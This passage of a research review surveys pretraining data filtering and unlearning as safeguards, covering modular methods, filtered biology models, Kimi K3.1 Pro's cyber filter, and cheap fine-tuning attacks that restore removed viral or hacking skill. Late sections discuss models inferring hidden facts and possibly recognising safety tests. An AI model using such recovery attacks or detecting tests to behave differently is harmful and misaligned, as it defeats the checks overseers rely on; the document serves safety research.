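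GRAM's advantage over filtering was clearest when the researchers removed half the labels at random and trained models with 400 million parameters. The average ratio for the forbidden subjects, where lower means better removal, was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. GRAM did only slightly worse on the core text, scoring 0.96 compared with 0.99 for filtering.

A simpler method did nearly as well as GRAM when all the labels were present. The researchers trained a model on filtered text, froze it, and trained a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each sensitive subject. This method is easier to justify than GRAM because the frozen model never learns from text labelled as sensitive. But with half the labels missing, the method did no better than filtering. Switching on several adapters at once also made the model worse, whereas GRAM's modules worked together even though they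 had never trained together.

There is less evidence on durability. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from the removed subject, and GRAM resisted relearning it about as well as filtering did. They describe this amount of data as what a limited adversary would have, and expect larger attacks to recover some of the knowledge. The results for the 2-billion- and 5-billion-parameter models come from single runs. At 5 billion, the GRAM model was better at its permitted subject than it should have been, which the researchers attribute to a change in how they combined updates during training. They also did not train the models to be assistants, and such further training might weaken the separation.

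The modules protect a hosted model only while the company controls who can switch them on. The developer would have to delete them before releasing the model's weights openly. Anyone who stole the complete model would also get the modules, which is not a risk with a model that never had them.

*Pristine Models*, from Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026), applies a similar idea to image generators. A picture of a gun on a beach also teaches a model about sand and sunlight, so the method splits each caption. "A dark assault rifle resting on sand" becomes "an assault rifle", which goes to a removable branch, and "a dark object resting on sand", which goes to a shared one. In the largest test, a model trained on all the images produced the forbidden object for 29.1 percent of requests, compared with 0.1 percent for a model trained only on permitted images and 1.6 percent for the new model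 with its removable branch taken out. On a test of image quality, the three scored 84.2, 79.3 and 82.3, respectively. The method recovered about 60 percent of the quality lost to filtering, but produced a few more forbidden images than filtering did.

### Experts that a data owner can withdraw

FlexOlmo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, keeps restricted data completely separate by never using it to change shared weights. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (*FlexOlmo*, 2025) designed it for organisations that want to contribute to a model without handing over their data. They first trained a public model with 7 billion parameters. Each data owner then copies the public model, freezes the copy, and trains an additional component, called an expert, alongside it. The finished model combines the experts with the public model, and a router chooses which of them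 to use for each token.

An owner who later withdraws can have the expert and its router entry removed. This removes all influence of the owner's data, because the data changed nothing else. The guarantee is much stronger than selective masking or GRAM can offer, and it does not need to be tested by trying to recover the data.

However, the guarantee covers a dataset, not a subject, so the model can still learn about the subject if the public text discusses it. Shi and colleagues used a classifier to take news articles out of the public text and trained a separate news expert. Removing that expert made the model worse at writing news but hardly affected unrelated tasks. For a dangerous subject, a developer would still need a good filter for the public text, so FlexOlmo does not solve the problem of missing labels.

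Keeping the data apart also has drawbacks, though the loss in performance is modest. In a test with four experts, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 across a range of benchmarks, compared with 36.9 for the public model alone. A similar model trained on all the data together scored 51.5 with about twice as much training compute, and 46.3 with an equal amount. FlexOlmo also takes more computing to run, because several experts process each token. A version with three experts used 2.5 times as much computing per token as an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters.

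### Facts in a database

A developer could instead take individual facts out of the weights. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) trained models to look facts up in a database, as Co-LMLM also does. They used a language model to mark specific facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Each fact consisted of an entity, a relation and a value, such as "Napoleon, date of birth, 15 August 1769". The resulting database held 54.6 million facts.

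The model is trained with each database value in its context, but it is not trained to predict that value. It learns to write a query for a fact, such as Napoleon's date of birth, and to continue the sentence once the database has supplied the answer. This resembles Rathi and Radford's masking, except that the model also learns where to find what it has not memorised.

The approach made small models much more accurate. On short biographies, a model with 382 million parameters scored 31.9 for factual accuracy with the database, while a model of the same design without one scored 14.0. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, scored 34.0. The database models did about as well as ordinary ones on general tests of language understanding.

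The developer makes the model forget a fact by deleting its entry. Zhao and colleagues tried this on TOFU, a standard unlearning test about fictitious people. The model met the test's statistical criterion for forgetting without further training and kept its other abilities. As with a hand-written knowledge base, an auditor can search the entries for a forbidden subject.

The auditor still could not tell what is in the weights. The model that marks the facts will miss some, and the language model can memorise those in the usual way. Many kinds of knowledge, such as an explanation of why an experiment failed, also don't fit the format, which holds single values such as a date of birth. The researchers limit their method to simple facts about entities, so it suits personal data better than dangerous science. Anyone who controls the database can also easily reverse a deletion by adding the entry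 again.

### Training against a subject

All of these methods aim at a model that is merely ignorant once the developer has removed the relevant part. With DETER, Glarou and Jaggi try to make the model actively bad at the subject, so that it will be slower to learn it later. They first filter out the most medical documents, which contain 20 percent of the training tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps on the remaining text, they take one step on the most medical of the removed documents in the opposite direction. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

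ordinary: θ ← θ − η · ∇L(permitted text),

suppression: θ ← θ + c · η · ∇L(medical text),

where θ is the model's weights and c is the strength of the suppression. The ordinary step makes the permitted text more probable, and the suppression step makes the medical text less probable.

Unlearning methods that use this kind of step after training tend to damage a model's general abilities. During pretraining, the ordinary steps can repair such damage as it occurs. Training programs smooth their steps with running averages of recent gradients, and Glarou and Jaggi kept separate averages for the two kinds of step. In a small model, loss on biology rose by 25.6 with shared averages and by 0.57 with separate ones. The shared version also looked far worse at medicine, but nearly all of that difference vanished within a few steps of fine-tuning.

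The table shows results for models with about one billion parameters. The first column of figures gives the number of fine-tuning tokens each model needed to match an unfiltered model at predicting medical papers. The other columns show how far each model's loss exceeded the unfiltered model's before this fine-tuning, so larger numbers mean worse performance.

| Method | Tokens to recover | Medical questions | Biology questions | General questions | General text |
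|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Document filtering and RMU | 0.15 million | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 | +0.06 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | +0.06 |
| DETER | 2.09 million | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | +0.01 |

Undoing DETER took about 20 times as much text as undoing filtering alone and 14 times as much as undoing filtering with RMU. DETER damaged knowledge of biology less than RMU or token filtering did, and only slightly more than document filtering. Its effect on general questions was the same as RMU's. Its advantage over document filtering grew with model size, from a factor of 3 in the smallest model, which had 113 million parameters.

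These ratios are impressive, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 percent of the model's pretraining data, and every model caught up with the unfiltered one within the attack budget. Recovery figures vary widely between studies, so DETER's 2.09 million cannot be compared with the 92 million tokens that selective masking withstood.

The results on medical questions are less favourable to DETER than the token counts. Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning the two largest models well past the point of recovery, to 0.08 percent of pretraining. The DETER models remained worse at medical questions than the document-filtered ones, but by the end they were no worse than the token-filtered ones. DETER may therefore slow an attacker mostly early in fine-tuning. Glarou and Jaggi suggest combining it with token filtering but have not tried this.

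It is also unclear why suppression works. It may remove medical knowledge that the model would otherwise pick up from the remaining text, or it may arrange the weights so that medicine is harder to learn. The second possibility would be new, because filtering and confinement can at best leave a model as ignorant as one that never saw the subject. Each model came from a single pretraining run. A developer would also have to choose the suppressed text carefully, because the model would be trained to make bad predictions on any harmless document included by mistake.

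### Copying an unlearned model

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) proposed another way to make unlearning last. They used distillation, which means training one model, the student, to reproduce the predictions of another, the teacher. The teacher has gone through unlearning, and the student is a new model.

The method exploits Deeb and Roger's finding that unlearned facts tend to stay in the weights. The student starts from random weights and learns only from the teacher's predictions, so facts that don't affect those predictions can't reach it. Facts that are only suppressed in the teacher could therefore be absent from the student.

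The student can learn any virology that the teacher's predictions still reflect, so distillation works only to the extent that those predictions leave it out. Training a new model also uses much of the compute that unlearning would save. Distillation may still appeal to a developer who cannot label the whole training collection well enough to filter it, or who planned to train a smaller copy of the model anyway.

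## Released models whose developers left data out

Most of the filtered language models described so far were purely experimental. In biology, some developers have released models trained without dangerous data. These models learn from genetic sequences instead of prose, and most are open-weight.

### ESM3-open and Evo 2

Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. A protein language model learns to predict missing letters in these strings, and a genome language model does much the same with the four letters of DNA. To predict well, a model has to learn patterns that reflect how living things work, so biologists can use it to estimate the effect of a mutation or to suggest new sequences. It might also help someone design a dangerous virus.

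*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) describes data filtering as the default safeguard for such models. One of its two examples is ESM3-open, a protein model. Its developers removed sequences found only in viruses, along with any sequences, viral or not, that appear on the US government's list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. They also took away the model's ability to follow prompts about viruses and toxins. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, the developers found that filtering made the model much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins.

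Evo 2 is a genome model with up to 40 billion parameters. Its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of its training data because they did not want an openly shared model to help people design human viruses. They reported that Evo 2 predicts these viruses less well than it predicts viruses that infect bacteria. This suggests that the filter worked, but the two groups might also differ in how predictable they are.

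Filtering biological sequences is simpler than filtering prose because public databases record which organism each sequence comes from. A developer can exclude viruses mostly by label, without the kind of classifier that Chen and colleagues struggled with. If filtering fails for these models, poor labels are unlikely to be the reason.

### What further training did to Evo 2

Black and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 harmful viruses that infect people and kept another 12 genomes for testing. For comparison, they fine-tuned a second copy on bacteriophages. They withheld their code and some details of their method because of the risk of misuse.

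The first test used perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the model's average loss, or roughly the number of equally likely letters the model is choosing between. A model that guessed DNA letters at random would score 4. On the 12 test viruses, Evo 2 scored 3.83, barely better than guessing. The copy trained on human viruses scored 3.55 and the copy trained on bacteriophages scored 3.73, but the difference between those two was not statistically significant. On the 110 viruses used for training, perplexity fell much further, from 3.84 to 2.16, though some of that improvement is probably due to memorisation.

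The second test measured how well the models could predict which mutations help the virus that causes Covid escape antibodies. None of the models had trained on that virus. The copy trained on human viruses scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the original Evo 2 and the bacteriophage copy did no better than chance. So the extra training helped a little even with a virus it didn't include. But EVEscape, a specialised tool, scored 0.8, so it would be a better choice for anyone who wanted these predictions.

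The study cannot show how much of the lost ability came back, because it had no version of Evo 2 trained on the missing viruses from the start. A score of about 0.6 from such a model would mean that the fine-tuning undid the filter completely, while a score of 0.8 would mean that most of the filter's effect survived. Black and colleagues also had to shorten the stretch of DNA that the model reads at once, from a million letters to about four thousand, which may have weakened the model. They tested only its predictions, not its ability to generate sequences.

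They give another reason to doubt that perplexity measures danger. A vaccine developer needs its designs to work, but an attacker can tolerate many failures. A model that usually predicts viruses badly but very occasionally produces a working, unfamiliar design could therefore be more worrying than one that predicts better but never departs from known viruses.

Scale AI worked with Princeton University and others on BioRiskEval, a set of evaluations for biological models. Scale AI reports that, despite the filtering, harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of models like Evo 2, where common techniques can recover it. If so, the models must have learned it from permitted sequences or from some that the filter missed.

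### Protein models trained with and without viruses

In October 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and academic partners published the comparison that the Evo 2 study lacked, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained 23 models from scratch using the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models. The models had 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million or 3 billion parameters. They trained some on a full collection of about 49.5 million protein sequences and each of the others on one of four filtered versions. Each broader filter removed everything that the narrower ones removed.

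| What the filter removed | Sequences removed | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses, and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The second filter resembles the one used for Evo 2, and the third is closer to the one used for ESM3-open. The researchers did not train the largest model with the two narrowest filters.

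The researchers tested the models in three ways. First, the models had to fill in hidden amino acids in proteins they had not seen. Second, they had to rank mutations by their effect on a protein. The researchers compared these rankings with laboratory measurements from 217 experiments, 31 of them on viral proteins, using a correlation in which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Third, the researchers checked whether a simple probe could use a model's internal activity to find pairs of amino acids that are far apart in the chain but touch when the protein folds.

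Filtering made the models worse at all three tasks for viral proteins, at least at the larger sizes. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.161, which means the probability the model gave to the correct amino acid fell by about 15 percent on average. Loss on non-viral proteins changed by at most 0.008 at any size, equivalent to a change in probability of less than 1 percent. The larger models became slightly better at finding touching pairs of amino acids in non-viral proteins.

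The damage grew with model size, as Rathi and Radford had found with medical text. The first two columns of results below are for models trained without any viral proteins. The last column shows how much fine-tuning models trained without viral or similar proteins needed to match the unfiltered models' loss on proteins from bacteriophages and unclassified viruses.

| Parameters | Change in mutation score, viral proteins | Change in touching pairs found, viral proteins | Computing cost of recovery |
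|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | No clear change | −1.6 points | About $1 |
| 650 million | −0.07 | −1.7 points | About $15 |
| 3 billion | −0.12 | −2.8 points | $47 to $79 |

The gap widened because the unfiltered models kept improving. From the smallest size to the largest, their mutation score on viral proteins rose by 0.196, while the score of the models trained without viruses rose by only 0.071. On non-viral proteins, both groups gained almost the same amount. A developer who filters out viruses and then builds a bigger model therefore gets about a third of the usual improvement on viral proteins and nearly all of it on other proteins.

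### One family of viruses

Most of the damage behind these averages involved Retroviridae, the family that includes HIV. At 3 billion parameters, this family accounted for about 77.5 percent of the increase in loss on viral proteins, counting only families with at least 20 test sequences. It was also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that the mutation score had fallen. Its score fell by 0.342, compared with 0.018 for the family that includes influenza.

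The filter probably reduced performance most on retroviruses because the unfiltered models were best at them. ESM-2 models are rather poor at viral proteins in general, and a filter cannot remove an ability that a model would not have had anyway. For influenza, the filter had almost no measured effect on mutation scores, so it gave little protection, but the unfiltered models also had little ability to remove. The same filter might reduce performance much more in a newer model that was good at influenza proteins.

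Narrow filters mostly affected the families they removed. A model trained without human viruses predicted most other viruses about as well as the unfiltered model. At 650 million parameters, a broad filter that removed 42 times as many sequences as a narrow one raised the loss on viral proteins by only 1.6 times as much. The models seemed to need data from a particular family to become good at it and did not generalise easily from others, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to control access to a few dangerous data sets.

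### Recovery for less than 80 dollars

Fine-tuning the filtered models on the missing viruses restored almost all of the lost performance. The researchers estimated that the most compute-intensive case took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end processor. Some individual mutation scores stayed below those of the unfiltered model, and the fine-tuning made the models slightly worse at non-viral proteins. But after the researchers trained the recovered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements, it performed almost exactly like the unfiltered one.

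Training the filtered model on measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins also closed 63 percent of its original gap in viral mutation scores, but only 33 percent of the gap on a separate set of viral experiments. The unfiltered model improved with the same training too, so it stayed ahead.

The price of 80 dollars probably overstates what an attacker would need to spend. It covers matching the unfiltered model on bacteriophages, which an attacker is unlikely to care about, and on unclassified viruses. These took the most computation, 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs at 650 million parameters (an exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations). Proteins from viruses on government control lists took 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs. For influenza and for other viruses that infect humans, the filtered model had already caught up when the researchers first checked, at no more than 0.6 exaFLOPs.

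The researchers trained each model only once and stopped earlier than ESM-2's original developers had. The gap was still growing at that point, so longer training would probably have made filtering look more effective. The tests measured skill with viral proteins, and nobody yet knows how to convert a correlation score into a risk of harm. The researchers left the work of finding suitable data out of the cost, which they consider reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public.

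### Comparing recovery costs

The same paper estimates the cost of the attack on the 6.9-billion-parameter language models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered text. The four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two processors, so a single run takes nearly 10 processor-hours and costs about 50 dollars. A footnote adds that this estimate assumes the attacker already has a suitable data set, and that some attackers may not have one or may not know how to fine-tune a language model.

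The 50-dollar attack recovered only part of the lost performance, and a full recovery would cost more. O'Brien wrote that the model improved but stayed well below the unfiltered one, which agrees with the original study's results. AISI's researchers therefore overstated the recovery when they described the attack's 305 million tokens as enough to regain the lost performance. Casper, O'Brien's co-author, overstated the model's resistance. He told the University of Oxford (2025) that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts", although further training did raise its scores.

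Recovery costs from different experiments are easier to compare if they are all in the same unit. A common rule of thumb for the computing that training requires is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

AISI's assumptions about prices and efficiency imply a cost of about $3.30 per exaFLOP. For the attack on the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the rule gives 12.6 exaFLOPs, or about $42, which is close to the paper's estimate. The table applies the same method to the other experiments.

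| Filtered model | Parameters | What counted as recovery | Tokens needed | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, biology text | 6.9 billion | Accuracy on biology questions | More than 305 million | More than $42 |
| AISI, viral proteins | 3 billion | Loss on viral proteins | 0.8 to 1.3 billion | $47 to $79 |
| AISI, viral proteins | 3 billion | Score for ranking mutations | 0.3 to 0.4 billion | $16 to $23 |
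| Shilov and colleagues, biology articles (weak filter) | 254 million | Loss on biology articles | 85 million | About 40 cents |
| Glarou and Jaggi, medical documents | 1.03 billion | Loss on medical papers | 0.1 million | Less than 1 cent |
| Glarou and Jaggi, DETER | 1.03 billion | Loss on medical papers | 2.1 million | About 4 cents |

The amount of computing needed for recovery differs by a factor of more than 10,000, and much of the difference comes from what each study counted as recovery. Loss on medical papers is probably easier to match than accuracy on expert questions, but loss is not always easier. The 3-billion-parameter protein model needed about three times as much computing to match the unfiltered model's loss as to match its mutation score. A figure for recovery computing therefore means little unless the study states which test the model had to pass.

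Model size also matters, but its effect differed between the studies. AISI's larger protein models needed a larger share of their pretraining data to recover their loss on viral proteins, while Rathi and Radford's larger language models needed a smaller share. AISI's researchers had expected larger models to need fewer tokens because they learn faster from each one. The larger models did learn faster, but filtering had also left them further behind.

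None of these attacks requires enough computing to deter anyone. At these model sizes, the obstacles are skill and data, and data is an obstacle only if it is hard to find. Viral protein sequences are in public databases, but detailed practical knowledge about producing a weapon may be much harder to collect. If so, filtering could protect a language model better than it protects a protein model, even if attacking each took the same amount of computing.

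### What the makers of general models disclose

Companies that make general-purpose language models reveal much less about their filters. Casper and colleagues note that model cards, the documents that describe a released model, often leave out how much data the developer removed and how much computing the filtering took.

The main negative result comes from OpenAI's gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found one version of filtering ineffective on that model. They suggest that success may depend on the details of the filter, but without those details nobody can tell which ones mattered. O'Brien found the result hard to reconcile with the success of *Deep Ignorance* and Anthropic's experiment, and called for more public research.

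AISI's paper cites Meta's technical report on Llama 3 and Google's on Gemma 3 as evidence that filtering is common in commercial models. But "filtering" can mean several things. Casper and colleagues describe blocking websites with a lot of adult or toxic content as a common practice, though not a standard one, and blocking those sites does not remove virology. They also conclude from the research so far that filtering out a whole field of science can produce a lasting safeguard, while filtering out toxic language or a very narrow scientific topic does not. A company's statement that it filtered its training data is therefore uninformative unless the company also names the subject it removed.

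Anthropic has published more about its method than the other developers, but its 2025 post describes only an experiment. The results do not show how much a filter has changed what any released version of Claude knows.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, does little to fill these gaps. Its examples of safety measures for the most capable models include filtering and cleaning the training data and training a model to refuse requests, but it does not set a standard for how much a filter should remove. Companies that sign the code agree to keep records of how they selected and processed their data, but these records are mainly for regulators, and the code only encourages companies to consider publishing them.

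### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with roughly three trillion parameters. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cybersecurity data from the model's training but kept general programming data. It said it did not want to release open weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability.

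*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the filter's effect with a private test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to turn each flaw into a working attack. A version trained without the filter succeeded on 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version succeeded on 81.0 percent.

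The filter doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the model still succeeded about four times out of five and did better than its predecessor, Kimi K3. The ability was increasing for other reasons, and filtering only slowed its growth.

The timing of the filter may partly explain this. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 that had received much more training after pretraining. Maier reports that the company removed security data from two of the later stages, one of them reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. The model therefore probably kept whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining. Filtering that started late was much less effective in Rathi and Radford's experiments, and Moonshot seems to have started even later. Outsiders cannot check what the original model learned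 from because the model card does not disclose the pretraining data, as NVIDIA notes on its page for Kimi K3.

Filtering may also be a poor way to limit hacking ability. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one, and Moonshot deliberately kept the model good at programming. Its test supplied the code and a hint, so it required more reasoning than recall of facts. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit dangerous abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

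In December, AISI tested the released model on three cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well as a closed model Anthropic had released in June, a level no open-weight model had reached before. In July, AISI had estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, and it found that this gap had broadly held. Any delay the filter caused in the spread of hacking ability was too short to show up in that estimate.

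O'Brien thinks one could plausibly accuse Moonshot of using the filter to look safer than it is, since the headlines mentioned the reduction but not how small it was. But the size of the reduction is known only because Moonshot published both scores, whereas most developers have published neither.

### Why an undisclosed filter cannot be judged from outside

Outsiders can test what an open-weight model knows, as AISI did, but they cannot tell how much of the result is due to filtering. That would require comparing it with an unfiltered model of the same design and training, which only the developer could afford to build. A low score on questions about viruses could come from filtering, the model's small size or suppressed knowledge. A high score could come from a filter that missed relevant text, or from the model inferring answers from the data that remained.

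Fine-tuning a model on harmless text can reveal knowledge that was only suppressed, but testers need the unfiltered model's score to tell whether they have recovered all of it. Outsiders often cannot run this test on hosted models, and the tests they can run may measure the company's refusals and output filters instead of the model's knowledge.

Developers have some reason to keep the details private, because a full list of what they removed would show an attacker which material to collect. However, they could publish the general subject, the share of the data removed and the scores of a filtered and an unfiltered model without helping an attacker much. Maier suggests asking other companies for the comparison that Moonshot made. For a very large model, a second full training run would be too expensive, so the comparison would have to use smaller models or cover only the later stages of training.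 It might then miss the effects of filtering at full size.

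## Evidence on working out what was left out

A model may answer a question about a subject left out of its training because the filter let some text through, or because the model worked out the answer from what it was allowed to learn. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* gives a simple example of the second case. A model that has unlearned that Mount Fuji is a volcano can infer this if it still knows that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters.

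A model could infer an omitted fact either during training or while in use. During training, it might see so many hints about craters and ash that its weights come to represent Mount Fuji as a volcano, and it would then answer as quickly as if it had read the fact. Alternatively, the weights may hold only the separate clues, which the model puts together when someone asks. A monitor may catch this second kind of inference, because a model that reasons while in use often writes its reasoning down before it answers, but inference during training leaves no such record. If a user supplies the fact at run time by pasting in an article about the mountain, the model doesn't have to infer it at all.

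### Naming Paris from distances alone

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested for inference during training. They gave Paris the code name "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on statements of its distance and direction from other cities. One statement put it 16,900 km from Sydney. That is true of every point on a large circle, and no single statement identifies the city. The researchers used only cities at least 2,000 km away and added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them to memorised figures. They then asked ordinary questions, such as which country City 50337 is in, without showing the model any distances or letting it reason in writing.

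They did the same for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, with about 5,000 statements for each city. On average, the fine-tuned models named the right city 56 percent of the time. Four other tasks used different kinds of hidden information.

| Task | Training text | Hidden information | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions to known cities | Which city a code name stands for | Right city 56% of the time |
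| Coins | Single coin flips | How biased each coin is | Low accuracy, but better than the baseline |
| Functions | Pairs of inputs and outputs | A rule such as "add 14" | Correct definitions for most simple rules |
| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs from two unnamed rules | Which two of five rules produced them | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s are odd or even | The value of each hidden digit | 80% probability on the correct value |

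In the coin task, the evidence is spread thinly over many flips. The model has to tell a coin that lands heads 80 percent of the time from one that does so 70 percent of the time, and a single head favours the first coin by a factor of only 8/7. Treutlein and colleagues calculate that 90 percent confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models seldom stated the right bias outright, but 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight versions of GPT-4 gave the possible answers probabilities that distinguished the two coins.

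GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave both models. They left the functions task out of the comparison because fine-tuning GPT-4 on it would have cost too much. They think the ability may improve with scale, but two models that may differ in many ways are not enough to establish a trend.

Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the training documents in GPT-3.5's prompt, again without letting it reason in writing. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on every task and essentially failed on cities, coins and parity. This suggests that the fine-tuned models had inferred the hidden information during training and were not just recalling a few examples when questioned. The comparison doesn't show that training is generally better for learning from evidence, because the researchers chose the tasks to bring out this ability.

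The researchers are cautious about what their results mean for dangerous knowledge. Performance varied between runs and with the wording of the prompt, and they thought 2024 models were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety. Their training documents were also all about one narrow task, while real hints about a withheld fact would be scattered among much irrelevant text. But they add that the variety of real text could make such inferences easier.

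### Failing to combine two facts

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, tested whether models could make an inference that looks easier, and found almost no sign that they could. A model that has learned that Joe Biden was born in 1942, and that Stephen Hawking was born in the same year as Biden, should be able to infer Hawking's birth year. To make sure the answers weren't already in any model's training data, the researchers invented people with names like "ReverentDawn" and gave them random birth years between 1991 and 2010. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 until it got over 90 percent of these facts right, then asked it about facts that followed from two of those it had learned.

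The table shows percent accuracy for the three simplest tasks.

| What the model had to combine | Guessing | Facts in the training text | Facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two birth years, to say whether they match | 50 | 50.8 | 100 |
| One birth year and a "same year" link, to give another birth year | 5 | 5.0 | 100 |
| Two "same year" links, to infer a third | 50 | 50.5 | 89.3 |

Placing the two facts next to each other in the training text raised accuracy by two points at most on these tasks. Worked examples of the reasoning didn't help much either. When Hu and colleagues trained the model to state the relevant facts before answering, it got better at comparing two birth years, but it still did no better than guessing when it had to recall a link between two people. They conclude that the model had trouble retrieving what it had stored, since it reasoned well about the same facts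 when they were given in the prompt.

The two studies are compatible. Treutlein and colleagues gave their models thousands of observations about each city, all of which pointed to a place the models already knew. Hu and colleagues' model had to find and combine two particular facts about strangers. A withheld step in a scientific procedure could be like either case. If hundreds of permitted papers reflect the step's effects, a model might infer it during training. If the step follows only from two obscure findings in unrelated papers, a model like Llama 2 probably wouldn't connect them. However, many newer models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which lets them recall one fact at a time. Hu and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence about inference during training than about what a current model can work out when asked.

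### Concepts the model already has

Research on what happens inside these models helps to explain the Paris result. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the city and function tasks, along with some others, on Google's Gemma 3 12B. They fine-tuned a small set of extra weights attached to a single layer and looked at what those weights added to the layer's activations. It was nearly the same vector, up to its size and sign, for very different pieces of text, including an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The fine-tuning had therefore done little more than

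new activations = old activations + v,

where v is a fixed vector. Training v directly, with no other changes to the model, also let it answer questions about the hidden city or function.

The researchers' hypothesis, which they call "fuzzy", is that the model already represents the hidden concept and fine-tuning just steers its activations towards it. On this view, Gemma learned to treat a code name as another word for Tokyo, which made everything it already knew about Tokyo available. It did not work out what Tokyo is from a list of distances. The effect almost disappeared for cities and functions when the researchers adjusted every layer instead of one.

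If the hypothesis is right, the Paris experiment is weaker evidence against data filtering than it first appears. A model trained without virology would have no existing concept for the hints to point to, so it would have to build one. The experiment is more worrying for a developer who deletes a single link between two concepts but leaves the concepts in place, as many unlearning methods do.

An agent may work out circumstances that its developers want to hide from it, because a model can infer a whole setting from a narrow clue if it already knows about such settings. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which training a model to give 19th-century bird names made it generally behave as if it were living in that century.

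Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested whether a model could recognise itself from a description. They trained GPT-4o on 300 questions and answers for each of three invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that always replies in German. The training text described the chatbots' habits but contained no examples of their replies. When the researchers then showed the model a conversation in which its own earlier replies were in German and asked for its name, it became more likely to answer "Pangolin". It failed to identify the other two chatbots, one that gives only wrong yes-or-no answers and one that uses words that begin with vowels. The smaller GPT-4o mini struggled with all three names.

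One success out of three is a modest result, and GPT-4o is now an old model. But an agent that has read about a certain kind of safety test might recognise one in the same way, even if its developers never tell it that it is being tested. Concealing a test would then achieve little unless the developers also removed descriptions of such tests from the training text.

### How much has to go before a fact is safe

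A user can deduce a fact from related facts that a model reveals, and Wu and colleagues measured how much the model would have to forget to prevent this. They used an invented family of 100 people, with 400 facts about who is related to whom and 300 about birth years, birthplaces and jobs. Blocking every way of deducing one relationship, such as that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, can require removing more than ten facts. The calculation is close to kernel contraction, except that the facts are stored in a network's weights.

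Wu and colleagues call this "deep unlearning" and score it with two numbers. Of the minimal sets of facts whose removal would block the deduction, they take the one that the method came closest to removing completely. Then

recall = facts in that set that the model lost / all facts in that set,

accuracy = facts outside that set that the model kept / all facts outside that set.

Recall has to reach 1 before the target is safe, because anything less leaves at least one route open.

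The researchers tried four unlearning methods on four models, removing 55 target relationships one at a time. No method averaged 0.8 on both measures for any model. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the target fact less probable, did best. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, it kept 77 percent of the other facts when recall was at least 0.8. Making one relationship hard to deduce therefore removed roughly 160 of the 700 facts the model had learned about the family. Most of the lost facts were closely related to the target. In the Llama models, more than 80 percent of the biographical facts survived, but only about 60 percent of the family relationships did. Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter method kept only 7 to 21 percent of the other facts at the same level of recall.

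Gradient ascent could easily remove the target fact alone without much damage, so it would have looked successful in a test that covered only that fact. Even these scores may overstate how well unlearning works, because Wu and colleagues taught the models about the family by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger's experiments suggest that knowledge from fine-tuning is easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining.

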